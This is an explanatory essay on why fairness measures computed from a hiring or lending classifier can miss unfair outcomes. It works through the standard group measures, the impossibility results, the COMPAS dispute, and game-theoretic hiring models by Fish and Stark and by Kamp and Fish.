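# Why a fair classifier does not guarantee fair hiring or lending: strategic interaction between decision-makers and applicants

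## What fairness measures test and what they hold fixed

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether the rules organisations use to sort people, such as a bank's credit model or an employer's screening test, treat different groups fairly. Researchers in the field have mostly proposed fairness measures, which are tests computed from a rule's decisions on a given population. The simplest example is comparing the rates at which a firm hires men and women. These tests treat the population as fixed, but real employers, lenders and applicants respond to a rule and to one another, so a rule can pass the test and still be part of an unfair outcome. Fish and Stark (2022) make the strongest version of this argument in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*.

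Suppose a delivery company receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B. It gives everyone the same test and hires 50 people from each group. It then puts the recruits from group B on the night shift. News of this spreads, and the next year only 40 people from group B apply. They do as well on the test as the previous year's applicants did, so the company hires 20 of them. An auditor who compares hiring rates finds 50% for both groups in both years, even though the number of people hired from group B fell from 50 to 20.

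### Four group measures on one table

A classifier, or decision rule, turns what a firm knows about an applicant into a decision, such as hire or reject. In many classifiers, a model first computes a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to be qualified (or, in lending, to repay), and the firm then accepts everyone whose score reaches a cut-off. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) uses the example of a test marked from 0 to 100, with separate cut-offs for men and women. A cut-off of 101 for either group means the firm hires no one from that group.

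Suppose a firm's rule produces these decisions:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants hired | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants hired | 10 | 16 |
| Total hired | 50 | 32 |

The base rate, the share of a group that is qualified, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. D = 1 means the firm hires the person, Y = 1 means the person is qualified, and G is the person's group. The four standard group measures are as follows.

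- Statistical parity: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). The firm hires the same share of each group. Here it hires 50% of group A and 32% of group B, so the rule fails.
- Equal opportunity: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). Qualified people have the same chance in each group. That chance is 40/50 in group A and 16/20 in group B, which is 80% both times, so the rule passes.
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity, plus the same condition for unqualified people (Y = 0). The firm hires 10 of the 50 unqualified people in group A and 16 of the 80 in group B. Both come to 20%, and the rule passes again.
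- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B). The people the firm hires are equally likely to be qualified. In group A, 40 of 50 hires are qualified (80%); in group B, 16 of 32 are (50%). The rule fails.

So the same rule, applied to the same people, passes two of the tests and fails the other two. Which test matters depends partly on whose viewpoint one takes. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) suggests that equalized odds fits the viewpoint of the people being evaluated, since it compares people who are alike in the relevant respect. Predictive parity fits the viewpoint of the decision-maker, who has to act before anyone knows who will turn out well.

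*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity, and it raises two objections to statistical parity that the table can illustrate. First, the firm could satisfy statistical parity by choosing 50 people from group A with care and drawing 50 from group B by lottery, even though only about 10 of the 50 from group B would be qualified. Second, a rule that hired every qualified person and nobody else would take 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, which violates statistical parity but always satisfies equalized odds.

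Two further measures concern individuals. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2011) proposed individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar with respect to the task get similar decisions. Someone must first define how similarity is measured. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017) requires that a person get the same decision they would have got had they belonged to another group, with everything that group membership does not influence held fixed. Testing this requires a causal model of how group membership affects the person's other attributes.

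### Why equalized odds and predictive parity conflict

Could the firm in the table repair its rule so that predictive parity holds too? It could not do so and keep equalized odds. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one line of algebra. Let b be a group's base rate, t the share of its qualified people whom the firm hires, f the share of its unqualified people whom the firm hires, and v the share of hires who are qualified. In a group of N people the firm hires t × b × N who are qualified. For each of them it also hires (1 − v)/v who are not. Dividing the number of unqualified hires by the number of unqualified people, (1 − b) × N, gives

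f = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If v and t are the same in both groups and b differs, f has to differ. To raise v to 80% in group B while still hiring 80% of its qualified people, the firm would need f = 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. It would hire 4 unqualified people from group B instead of 16. Predictive parity would then hold, but an unqualified person in group A would be four times as likely to be hired as an unqualified person in group B. A useful rule can have the same v, t and f in both groups only if the base rates are equal or the rule never accepts an unqualified person.

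Chouldechova was writing about an ongoing dispute over COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe sold to courts to score defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, and with v and t equal across the groups, the formula gives a rate of wrongful high-risk labels about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger because t also differed, with the tool missing a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

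Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a closely related theorem about scores before anyone applies a cut-off. The first of their three conditions, calibration within groups, means, for example, that about 70% of the people in a group who get a score of 70% have the property being predicted. The other two are balance conditions, which require that people who have the property get the same average score in each group, and that people who lack it do too. All three conditions can hold together only if base rates are equal across groups or prediction is perfect. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

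### What the measures take as given

These measures depend on both the classifier and the applicants it is applied to. Suppose the base rate in group B rose to 50% and the firm kept its rule, still hiring 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people. It would now hire 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people from group B, and the same rule would pass all four tests. Hardt and colleagues call a measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of outcome, group and prediction, as all four group measures do. With two groups and yes-or-no outcomes and decisions, that distribution consists of eight numbers, which determine all four measures. These numbers do not show how people came to be in each cell of the table or what happens to them next.

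The first thing the table holds fixed is the number of qualified people, 50 in group A and 20 in group B. Patty and Penn observe that work on algorithmic fairness typically takes such traits as given, whereas in many economic models of statistical discrimination (the use of group membership to predict something unobserved about a person) people decide whether to acquire them. The conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity rests on the same assumption. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty 2026) points out that the conflict goes away if people's responses to the rule equalize the two base rates. In practice, a lender also finds out who repays only among the people it lent to, so the "qualified" row is partly guesswork for everybody else.

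The measures also take the contents of the application as given. Credit files can leave out relevant history. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of immigrant communities that historically borrowed and repaid through informal lenders, so their files understated how reliably they repaid. Applicants can also change what an application shows, for example by getting coached for a test, whether or not the coaching makes them better at the job.

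Who applies also matters, and it was the central issue in the delivery company's case. Creditors aim their offers at some people and not others, and lenders may discourage certain customers from applying. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a model can meet a fairness measure on its applicants even when the process that led people to apply, or kept them from applying, was unfair.

How the firm uses the score matters at least as much. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a score is often an input to a larger decision by a judge or loan officer. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy that gives everyone with a high-risk label a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference in average penalty between groups equals the extra penalty that the label adds, multiplied by the difference in how often the groups are wrongly labeled high-risk.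 If those rates differ by 20 percentage points and the label adds ten months, one group serves two months more on average. With the same classifier and error rates, the difference falls to six days if the label adds only one month.

The table omits other firms. Rejection by one employer harms a person much less if ten others are hiring than if all ten use the same test. Mitchell and colleagues trace this kind of omission to an assumption that one can judge each decision separately and add up the results. That assumption can fail even within a single bank, because refusing a loan to one family member may affect whether another can repay.

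Finally, the usual measures do not account for the terms of an offer. Researchers usually reduce a lending decision to grant or deny, although a loan also has an interest rate and a repayment period, and a job has a wage and a shift. A loan on bad terms can leave the borrower with a worse credit record than a refusal would. The measures also count every refusal equally, whether the applicant is a student who needs money for a degree or someone who wants a holiday home.

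### Strategies, best responses and equilibria

Once these things can change, predicting the outcome takes a little game theory. For example, a recruiter might have to decide whether to attend a careers fair at a college, and a student whether to go. If both go, the student gets a good job and the firm a good employee, which is worth 2 to each. Whoever goes alone wastes a day, for a payoff of −1. Staying away is worth 0. Each cell lists the student's payoff first.

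| | Recruiter attends | Recruiter stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Student attends | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Student stays away | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

A strategy is a plan that gives a player's action in every situation the player might face. For the student and the recruiter, it is a single choice of whether to attend. For a firm with many applicants, it may be an entire classifier, since a classifier gives an action for each possible applicant. Fish and Stark treat classifiers this way. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other, given what the other player does. For both the student and the recruiter, the best response is to attend if the other attends and to stay away if the other stays away.

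An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing their own while the others keep theirs. This game has one equilibrium in which both attend and another in which both stay away. In a third, unstable equilibrium, each attends with probability one third. Both players prefer to meet, but neither can make that happen alone, so what each does depends on what they expect the other to do. If p is the student's estimate of the chance that the recruiter will come, attending is worth 2p − (1 − p) to the student, who goes only if p is above one third.

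Suppose the firm has settled into recruiting at one college and not at another whose students are just as good. The difference persists even though nobody at the firm dislikes the second college and every student is acting sensibly. The firm may apply the same test to everyone it meets, but it meets nobody from the second college, so its hiring rate there is undefined rather than low.

### A weak claim and a strong one

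Two conclusions are easy to confuse. The weaker one is that a fair classifier does not ensure fairness once people respond to it. The stronger one is that no definition of fairness based only on the classifier can separate fair outcomes from unfair ones.

Someone who accepts the weak claim can keep their preferred measure, but will want the firm to recompute it every year and adjust the rule when the numbers drift. If the strong claim is true, that won't be enough, because the measure doesn't define fairness.

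Fish and Stark argue that earlier work on feedback loops supports only the weak claim that a constraint on the classifier alone may fail to keep a given fairness definition satisfied over time. They cite four papers, including Liu and colleagues' *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). On their reading, this work still treats satisfying the definition as the goal. An argument by the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, also seems to support only the weak claim: decisions based on predictions can backfire if people change their behaviour as their chances of selection change. This is a reason to doubt a policy, but it does not show that the definition of fairness is wrong.

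Hardt and colleagues came closer to the strong claim. They showed that two situations can have the same joint distribution of outcome, group and decision but differ in how fair they intuitively seem. An oblivious measure uses only that distribution, so it cannot distinguish them. But nobody in these situations responds to anything. The situations differ in how the features, the group and the outcome depend on one another, and a measure that uses causal assumptions, such as counterfactual fairness, might still detect that difference.

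Taken literally, the strong claim is easy to establish. The delivery company used the same rule in both years, and the outcome for group B was much worse in the second, so nobody could have told the years apart by inspecting the rule. A defender of group measures can reasonably reply that the auditor should have counted all 100 people in group B who would once have applied. The company hired 50 of them in the first year and 20 in the next, so statistical parity computed over all 100 detects the change. To answer this defense, an example has to keep the rule, the people and their qualifications the same, and vary only what the parties believe and how they respond. Fish and Stark designed their hiring game to do that.

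## The same hiring rule can produce a fair or an unfair outcome

Fish and Stark's game has a firm with a job to fill, a candidate who needs one, and a market around them. The firm makes a single wage offer between 0 and 3, which includes benefits. If the candidate accepts, the firm gets 2 minus the wage and the candidate gets the wage minus 1, so the job creates a total surplus of 1. The candidate breaks even at a wage of 1, the two sides split the surplus equally at 1.5, and the firm breaks even at 2. Both sides start with a need, so a candidate who ends up with no job gets −1, as does a firm that can't fill the post.

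The firm's classifier sets the offer for each candidate. If the candidate refuses, both turn to their outside options. The candidate works elsewhere at the market wage, and the firm hires somebody else at the wage the market requires. These two wages can differ. Every candidate would create the same surplus, so differences in skill can't explain differences in treatment.

### Why nobody discovers the mistake

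The equilibria described so far are Nash equilibria, which require players to be right about what the others would do, even in situations that never arise. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) relaxed this requirement. Players in a self-confirming equilibrium still make their best response to what they believe, but their beliefs have to be right only about events that occur, so they never see anything that contradicts those beliefs, however often they repeat the same play.

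In hiring, candidates and firms can both be badly wrong about the market for years. A candidate who accepts the first offer never finds out what other employers would have paid, and the firm never finds out what a replacement would have cost.

Fish and Stark's Proposition 3.1 gives two conditions under which this happens. The firm must believe that a replacement would cost at least as much as this candidate could earn elsewhere, and the candidate must believe that their outside wage is no higher than the firm thinks it is. The firm then offers exactly what it thinks the candidate could earn elsewhere, and the candidate accepts because they expect nothing better. The firm has no reason to change the offer, since it expects the candidate to reject anything lower and expects no saving from hiring someone else. Because the candidate accepts, neither of them tests their beliefs against the market.

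Those conditions do not include the true market wage, so any rule that assigns each candidate a definite wage between 0 and 3 can be part of a self-confirming equilibrium. It is enough that both sides believe the candidate's outside wage equals the offer and that the firm believes a replacement would cost 3.

### One offer, two outcomes

Now suppose the candidate could actually earn 1.5 elsewhere, a replacement would also cost the firm 1.5, and the firm offers 0.5. In the pessimistic case, both sides believe the candidate has no better option, so the candidate accepts. In the informed case, both know what the market pays, so the candidate refuses and takes a job elsewhere, and the firm hires somebody else at 1.5.

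| | Pessimistic case | Informed case |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's offer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Candidate's reply | accepts | refuses |
| Wage the candidate ends up with | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Candidate's payoff | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Firm's payoff | 1.5 | 0.5 |

An informed firm may keep making an offer it knows the candidate will refuse, because it gains nothing by raising it. If it offered 1.5, the candidate would accept, and the firm would pay the same 1.5 it now pays someone else. This outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium as well as a self-confirming one. Fish and Stark prove the general version as Proposition 3.2.

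The rule, the candidate, the candidate's skills and the real market are the same in both cases. The rule produces an offer of 0.5 each time, so no definition of fairness computed from the rule alone can distinguish the fair case from the unfair one. This is the argument for the strong claim. In the delivery company's case, statistical parity could be defended by counting everyone who would once have applied. That defense fails here because the same people apply both times and get the same offers. An auditor could find the difference by checking what people ended up earning, but would then be measuring the outcome in the market as well as the rule.

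The informed case depends on the firm's indifference. Suppose that finding and training a replacement raises the firm's outside wage to 1.7, while the candidate could still earn 1.5 elsewhere. An informed firm would then offer 1.5 and save 0.2. The offers in the two cases would differ, so an auditor could tell the cases apart by reading the rule. Proposition 3.2 avoids this by requiring that the firm's outside wage be no higher than the candidate's. Replacing people usually costs something, so in real markets a firm that knows its candidates have good options will often have a different rule from one that thinks they have none. The strong claim still holds, because one valid example is enough to refute a claim about every possible definition. But audits of offers may catch more in practice than the example suggests.

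### Is the low offer unfair either way?

A critic could accept the arithmetic and still call the rule unfair in both cases. A landlord who asks newcomers for triple the normal rent behaves badly even towards a newcomer who knows the local prices and walks away. On this view, the informed candidate was lucky to avoid being harmed by an unfair firm.

Fish and Stark acknowledge that someone might adapt an existing definition of fairness so that it condemns the rule in both cases, but they reply that existing definitions approve rules like this one. That is a good reply to someone defending statistical parity or equalized odds, but it doesn't address a critic who proposes a new standard, such as a minimum acceptable offer.

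I think the critic is right about the firm's conduct, at least if the firm knows what it is doing.

 

But judging conduct doesn't show how the candidates fare. One ends up below the break-even point and the other well above it, so a test that gives both the same result can't show whether outcomes are fair. Because the strong claim is about outcomes, the critic can maintain the same verdict on the offer without refuting that claim.

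Fish and Stark resist putting all the blame on the firm, because the outcome depends on what both sides believe. Threet makes a similar point about society in *Relational Egalitarianism and Emergent Social Inequalities*, arguing that unequal power and status can result from many choices, none of them malicious. But the model also fits a firm that knowingly exploits the candidate's mistake. This firm knows that the market pays 1.5 and that the candidate wrongly expects 0.5. It offers 0.5, the candidate accepts, and neither observes anything that contradicts their beliefs. Most people would blame this firm and excuse one that shared the candidate's error, although both firms use the same rule.

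### Equality as a relationship

The pessimistic case is unfair even though nobody in it need be malicious and every candidate might get the same offer. To explain why, Fish and Stark draw on *What Is the Point of Equality?*, a 1999 essay by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who favour distributive equality want individuals to have equal shares of some good, such as resources, opportunities or welfare. Those who favour relational equality want people to treat one another as equals, without hierarchies of status and power.

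Anderson's main target was luck egalitarianism, which Arneson (1999) describes as the view that justice should remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did not bring on themselves. In Fish and Stark's account, Anderson objects that such theories neglect people like stay-at-home caregivers and invite the state to pry into who deserves what. For Anderson, the aim should instead be to "create a community in which people stand in relations of equality to others". Material equality still matters to Anderson because people need enough resources to avoid oppression and to take part in society as equals.

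According to *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025), most research on fairness in machine learning relies on distributive equality, usually in the form of equal opportunity. One of Kong's examples, taken from a textbook, is that women who drive for Uber earn less than men. A study attributed the gap to experience, speed and location, and concluded that neither the algorithm nor the customers discriminated. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, who wrote the textbook, reply that harassment may drive women off the platform sooner, that people judge women more harshly for driving fast, and that women may avoid lucrative routes for safety. The platform can therefore treat every driver alike and still pay women less because of these burdens.

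In the hiring game, the unequal relationship is between the firm and the candidate. The firm treats the pessimistic candidate as worth less than an identical person whom everyone believed to have good options. Given their beliefs, the candidate has no sensible way to change this. Fish and Stark admit that there can be no hard evidence that this is unfair. They add that readers can follow the argument without accepting relational equality, as long as they find something unjust in the situation.

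They use this case to define "blatant unfairness" rather than fairness itself, much as earlier work on privacy had defined only its blatant absence. An equilibrium between two players is blatantly unfair to one of them if that player's payoff is zero or less, while some other equilibrium of the same game gives both players more than zero. The pessimistic case qualifies because the candidate gets −0.5, while in another self-confirming equilibrium the firm offers 1.5, the candidate accepts, and each gets 0.5. The informed case does not qualify, because the candidate's payoff is positive.

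Several features of the definition come from Anderson. The definition sets an absolute floor, so a firm can't satisfy it by treating everyone equally badly. It applies to the whole equilibrium, so a firm can't look fair by controlling who enters its hiring process. Applying it doesn't require showing that the candidate is skilled or deserving, or deciding which groups need protection. Fish and Stark also borrow Anderson's idea that equals owe each other justifications both could accept. They assume a candidate could never accept a payoff below zero when an alternative would have given both sides a positive one. The firm may be worse off under that alternative, as in the example, where its payoff would fall from 1.5 to 0.5.

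The result is still a test of payoffs, so two jobs with the same payoffs get the same verdict even if one employer humiliates its staff, unless the payoffs include the humiliation. For the same reason, the test would miss stereotypes that rank one group below another, which Kong thinks distributive equality cannot explain. Fish and Stark acknowledge that they haven't produced a full formal model of relational equality. Cass (2024), in *The distinctiveness of relational equality*, questions how clear the line is between distributive and relational equality. There is some evidence that money and social standing are connected. In the survey experiment *Does distributive inequality cause relational inequality?*, prompting people to think about income inequality made them perceive more unequal social status, though it did not change every perception the researchers measured.

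### Paying everyone equally badly

Fish and Stark use this definition to make a separate argument against existing measures. In their example, a firm offers every candidate a wage of 0, and everyone believes that no candidate will do better elsewhere. All the candidates accept and get a payoff of −1. Offering everyone 1.5 could also be an equilibrium, so the equilibrium with a wage of 0 is blatantly unfair.

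Their Corollary 3.5 shows that the rule still passes the standard fairness tests. Everyone gets the same offer, so the rule satisfies statistical parity, equalized odds, and individual and counterfactual fairness. It also satisfies predictive parity because all the candidates are equally qualified.

The rule also involves neither of the two kinds of discrimination that economists usually study. Taste-based discrimination means treating a group worse out of dislike, but this rule ignores group membership. Statistical discrimination requires a real difference between groups that the firm can exploit, but here every group creates the same surplus on average. The rule would also pass the Becker test, which compares the least productive person the firm hires from each group.

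Proposition 3.4 extends the result to any two-player game that has a blatantly unfair equilibrium, provided both players know the rules and each other's payoffs. The construction applies the firm's action in that equilibrium to one candidate, then chooses the decisions for everyone else so that the fairness measure is satisfied, which usually requires only giving everyone the same bad treatment.

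Predictive parity is harder to satisfy when base rates differ. Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified. If the firm offers everyone 0.5, then 50% of the people with that offer are qualified in group A but only 20% in group B, which violates predictive parity. A firm that can tell who is qualified could instead offer those people 0.5 and everyone else 0.4. Then, in both groups, everyone with the higher offer is qualified and nobody with the lower one is. This rule satisfies predictive parity, even though both offers are still below the break-even point. Fish and Stark concede that the proof is not especially difficult, since nothing restricts how the firm treats the remaining candidates.

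An obvious objection is that the argument has little to do with discrimination. Group measures compare people with one another, so a rule that treats everyone equally badly satisfies them. Low pay for everyone is a different wrong, and governments already have the minimum wage to address it.

In a variant of the example that partly supports this response, the firm offers 1.5 to group A and 0.5 to group B. The two groups are equally productive, but everyone believes that group B has poor options. By Proposition 3.1, this can also be a self-confirming equilibrium. Statistical parity and equalized odds both fail. Predictive parity still holds because everyone is qualified, and the economists' checks show no difference in productivity. So when false beliefs about the market hurt one group more than another, comparing offers reveals the harm, but tests based on productivity do not.

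Fish and Stark also partly concede the point about minimum standards. If a rule-maker required the smaller of the two shares to be as large as possible, the firm would have to offer 1.5 and the blatant unfairness would disappear. They describe their definition as compatible with such welfare-based approaches because it also sets a minimum. The approaches differ mostly in motivation, at least in games where the players know each other's payoffs. Fish and Stark expect them to diverge in more realistic settings, where people are unsure of their own goals and disagree about each other's, but leave that as an open question.

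A ban on offers of 1 or less would stop the firm from paying everyone badly, and an inspector could enforce it by looking only at the rule. The equal-pay example therefore shows that the usual measures are incomplete, but a better measure of the rule might still be adequate. However, the ban does not resolve the pair of cases with the 0.5 offer, because it also forbids the offer in the informed case, where the candidate goes on to earn 1.5.

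A test for blatant unfairness could not replace the group measures either. If a firm offered 1.99 to group A and 1.01 to group B, group A would get 99% of the surplus and group B 1%, but every payoff would be positive. The test has a bigger gap when jobs are scarce. Fish and Stark extend their definition to many players and consider a monopolist that has fewer jobs than applicants and offers each person either 1.5 or nothing. As long as the monopolist fills all its jobs, no allocation is blatantly unfair, even one that gives every job to group A, because one person can gain a job only if another loses it. Fish and Stark accept that this is the natural setting for group measures, but suggest that changing the setting through policy may be the better remedy. Blatant unfairness becomes possible again once other firms are hiring.

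### How long could the false belief last?

The two cases with the 0.5 offer can both occur only if someone is wrong about the market. A candidate who knows the market gets the higher of the offer and the outside wage, so in a given market the same offer always gives an informed candidate the same payoff. How relevant the example is to real hiring therefore depends on whether such mistakes last.

*Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) gives a theoretical reason to doubt it. The paper examines which false beliefs survive when people learn rationally and care about the future. If children grow up believing that lightning strikes criminals, they will commit a few crimes when young to see what happens, and most will discover that crime does not affect their risk of being struck. A law in the Code of Hammurabi made the accused jump into a river, on the theory that the guilty would drown. That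 belief is more likely to last, because few people commit crimes under such a law and potential accusers therefore rarely find out whether the innocent would drown too. In general, patient people are unlikely to stay mistaken about the direct results of changing their own behaviour, but mistakes about events further off can persist.

The candidate would discover the mistake by refusing a single offer. Say a candidate thinks there is a 90% chance that the market pays 0.2 and a 10% chance that it pays 1.5. Refusing an offer of 0.5 would bring 0.33 on average, 0.17 less than accepting, so someone looking for only one job should accept. But if the market does pay 1.5, knowing this is worth an extra 1 in every later job, or 0.1 per job on average given the 10% chance. With two later jobs ahead, the expected gain of 0.2 exceeds the loss of 0.17, so a patient candidate should refuse once to find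 out. The mistake is therefore most likely to last among people who change jobs rarely or can't afford to risk losing an offer.

Evidence from Germany suggests that many workers are in a similar position. *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, by Jäger, Roth and colleagues, compares what workers thought they could earn elsewhere with objective benchmarks. Workers whose pay would change by 10% if they switched to their outside option expected a change of only 1%. Those in low-paying firms underestimated wages elsewhere, and workers corrected their beliefs when told what similar people earned. The 2021 working-paper version includes a model in which such pessimism can keep workers in low-wage jobs and let employers pay less than well-informed workers would accept.

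This supports the candidate's side of the pessimistic case. The firm's side was less clear when MIT News (2024) reported on the study. Jäger did not yet know whether firms are aware of these misperceptions or are themselves mistaken about what competitors pay, and the team had surveyed managers to find out. The answer would help show whether real employers are closer to the innocent firm or to the one that knowingly exploits a mistake.

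The belief that a candidate has no other options could also make itself true, if every firm holds it and makes offers accordingly. Fish and Stark describe this possibility, but their formal game can't produce it because it treats the market as fixed. In *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024), by Serafina Kamp and Fish, outside options come from the bargaining itself, the parties start out fully symmetric, and threats have some of the effect that beliefs have here.

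### The choice of equilibrium and of zero

Whether an outcome counts as blatantly unfair also depends on which alternatives count as equilibria. Suppose the true market wage is 0.5, both for the candidate and for a replacement. The two sides' payoffs always add up to 1. The candidate can always get −0.5 by refusing, and the firm can always get at least 1.5 by making a low offer, so every Nash equilibrium gives them exactly those payoffs. If only Nash equilibria count, the outcome isn't blatantly unfair because there is no better alternative. If self-confirming equilibria also count, the outcome is blatantly unfair, because both sides could wrongly believe that the market wage is 1.5 and settle on it without ever discovering their mistake.

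So a firm with correct beliefs can be part of a blatantly unfair equilibrium, and the way out within the game is for the firm to adopt false beliefs. Fish and Stark notice this consequence and reply that calling one equilibrium unfair doesn't make the alternative fair, and that the right response may be to change the market.

A wage can be blatantly unfair even when nobody has false beliefs about the market. Suppose a replacement would cost the firm 2, while the candidate could earn only 0.5 elsewhere, and both know it. A wage of 0.5 is then a Nash equilibrium. So is a wage of 1.5, if the firm expects the candidate to refuse anything less, since paying 1.5 is better than paying 2. The lower wage is therefore blatantly unfair. But the candidate would be foolish to refuse an offer of 1 when the alternative is 0.5, so the higher wage depends on a bluff. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter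 concept, excludes such bluffs and leaves only the wage of 0.5, which is then no longer blatantly unfair. Fish and Stark acknowledge that the choice of equilibrium carries considerable moral weight and that small changes to a game can create or remove equilibria.

The position of zero matters just as much, because it marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable payoffs. In most of game theory, adding a constant to a player's payoffs changes nothing, but here it can change whether an outcome counts as unfair. If the candidate's break-even wage were 0.4, an accepted offer of 0.5 would no longer be blatantly unfair. If it were 1.6, even the offer of 1.5 would be blatantly unfair, because wages between 1.6 and 2 would leave both sides above zero. Fish and Stark assume that the firm and the candidate agree on where the line falls for each of them, but in real wage disputes the two sides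 often disagree about this.

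## Equally qualified candidates can end up with unequal wages

Fish and Stark's two cases depend on someone being wrong about the market, but better information would not always prevent unequal wages. Kamp and Fish describe a hiring market in which every belief is correct. All candidates are equally productive, all can walk away from a bad offer, and neither side starts with an advantage in bargaining. Even so, one group of candidates can end up with most of the surplus from their jobs while an identical group gets very little.

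### How firms and candidates bargain

Unmatched firms and candidates meet at random, and each pair bargains over a surplus of 1. A coin flip decides who proposes first, since going first is an advantage. If the other side accepts, the two leave the market and an identical pair replaces them, which keeps the mix of firms and candidates constant.

If the other side refuses a proposal, either party can walk out. If both stay, the side that refused makes the next proposal. Each extra round multiplies the value of a deal by a discount factor δ, so with δ = 0.9, a share of 0.5 is worth 0.45 if the deal comes one round later.

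Anyone who leaves has to find a new partner, and this outside option is worth τ times what they expect from a typical match. Kamp and Fish describe τ as the cost of leaving, but in their formula it is the fraction of that expected value that remains, so a lower τ means a greater loss from leaving. With τ = 0.3, a candidate who expects 0.5 from a typical match has an outside option of 0.15. A candidate's outside option therefore depends on how other firms treat candidates like them.

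### What makes a threat credible

Threatening to refuse a low offer helps a candidate only if the firm believes the threat. A threat is credible if the person making it would lose nothing by carrying it out when the time came. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out bluffs by requiring each player's strategy to be a best response from every point in the game, including points the players never reach if they all follow their strategies.

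Suppose δ = 0.9, τ = 0.3, and half the candidates belong to group A and half to group B. These shares of the surplus are then possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's share if the firm proposes first | 72.7% | 2.1% |
| Candidate's share if the candidate proposes first | 82.7% | 12.1% |
| Candidate's average share | 77.7% | 7.1% |
| Candidate's outside option | 23.3% | 2.1% |

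Firms keep 57.6% on average across the two groups, so a firm's outside option is 17.3%.

Suppose a firm offers a candidate from group A only 50%. The candidate refuses and, in the next round, offers the firm 19.2% and keeps 80.8%. After the delay, those shares are worth 17.3% to the firm and 72.7% to the candidate. The firm accepts because it could get no more by leaving, and the candidate gets much more than 50%. The threat to refuse is therefore credible, so a sensible firm offers 72.7% at the start.

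If a candidate from group B refuses an offer of 2.1%, however, the firm leaves. The candidate's outside option is also worth 2.1%, so the candidate gains nothing by refusing. The firm's threat to leave is credible because, if it stayed, the candidate would make the same counteroffer as a candidate from group A, and the firm would get 17.3%, the same as it gets by leaving.

So after either refusal, the firm does equally well whether it stays or leaves. The groups differ only in what everyone expects the firm to do. This expectation is self-fulfilling, because candidates from group B have a poor outside option exactly when other firms treat them the same way. It wouldn't help to tell members of group B what similar people earn, as Jäger and colleagues did with German workers, because they already know what they could earn elsewhere.

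### How unequal the wages can be

Theorem 1 of Kamp and Fish gives a range of possible outcomes. Let w_A and w_B be the shares that firms keep when they hire from each group, and let p be the chance that a firm's next candidate comes from group A. If τ is at most δ²/(1 + δ), a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists for any shares between 0 and 1 that meet three conditions:

- w_A and w_B are each at most ½ × (1 + δ − 2τ)/(1 − τ).
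- w_A is at least ½ × (1 − δ + 2τ(1 − p)w_B)/(1 − τp).
- w_B is at least ½ × (1 − δ + 2τp × w_A)/(1 − τ(1 − p)).

In the example, τ can be as high as 0.81/1.9 = 0.43, so τ = 0.3 is allowed. The most a firm can keep from group B is ½ × 1.3/0.7 = 0.929, which leaves group B with 7.1%. The least it can then keep from group A is ½ × (0.1 + 0.3 × 0.929)/0.85 = 0.223, which leaves group A with 77.7%. The third condition holds easily. The gap between the groups is 70.6 percentage points, which matches the general formula for the largest gap, (δ − τ)/(1 − τp) = 0.6/0.85 = 0.706.

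Under the same formula, if leaving becomes easier and τ rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the largest possible gap falls to 62.5 points. If group A grows from half the candidates to nearly all of them, the largest possible gap rises towards 86 points, because firms then have little to gain by leaving a candidate in group A to look for another.

Theorem 1 shows that unequal equilibria exist, but not that they are likely. With the same numbers, equal splits are also an equilibrium, as is the reverse case in which group B gets 78%. The model doesn't explain which group will do badly. Kamp and Fish suggest that social norms could decide this, such as one that discourages women from negotiating. But such a norm might itself have grown out of older inequalities in money or power. The model shows that a wage gap can persist among equals, but it doesn't show that real gaps began among equals.

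### What an audit would find

In this equilibrium, every candidate who meets a firm agrees on a wage in the first round. An auditor comparing hiring rates would therefore find no difference between the groups, but comparing wages would reveal the gap. Kamp and Fish accept that existing kinds of measure could detect it. Their market therefore does not support the strong claim, which requires a fair case and an unfair case that look the same to anyone inspecting the rule.

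*Beliefs, Relationships, and Equality*, an earlier version of the work by Kamp, Nkeng and colleagues, argues that existing remedies for discrimination assume it comes from an unequal distribution of something, such as skills or training data. This market has no such inequality to correct. A training programme for group B would be pointless because its members are already as skilled as everyone else.

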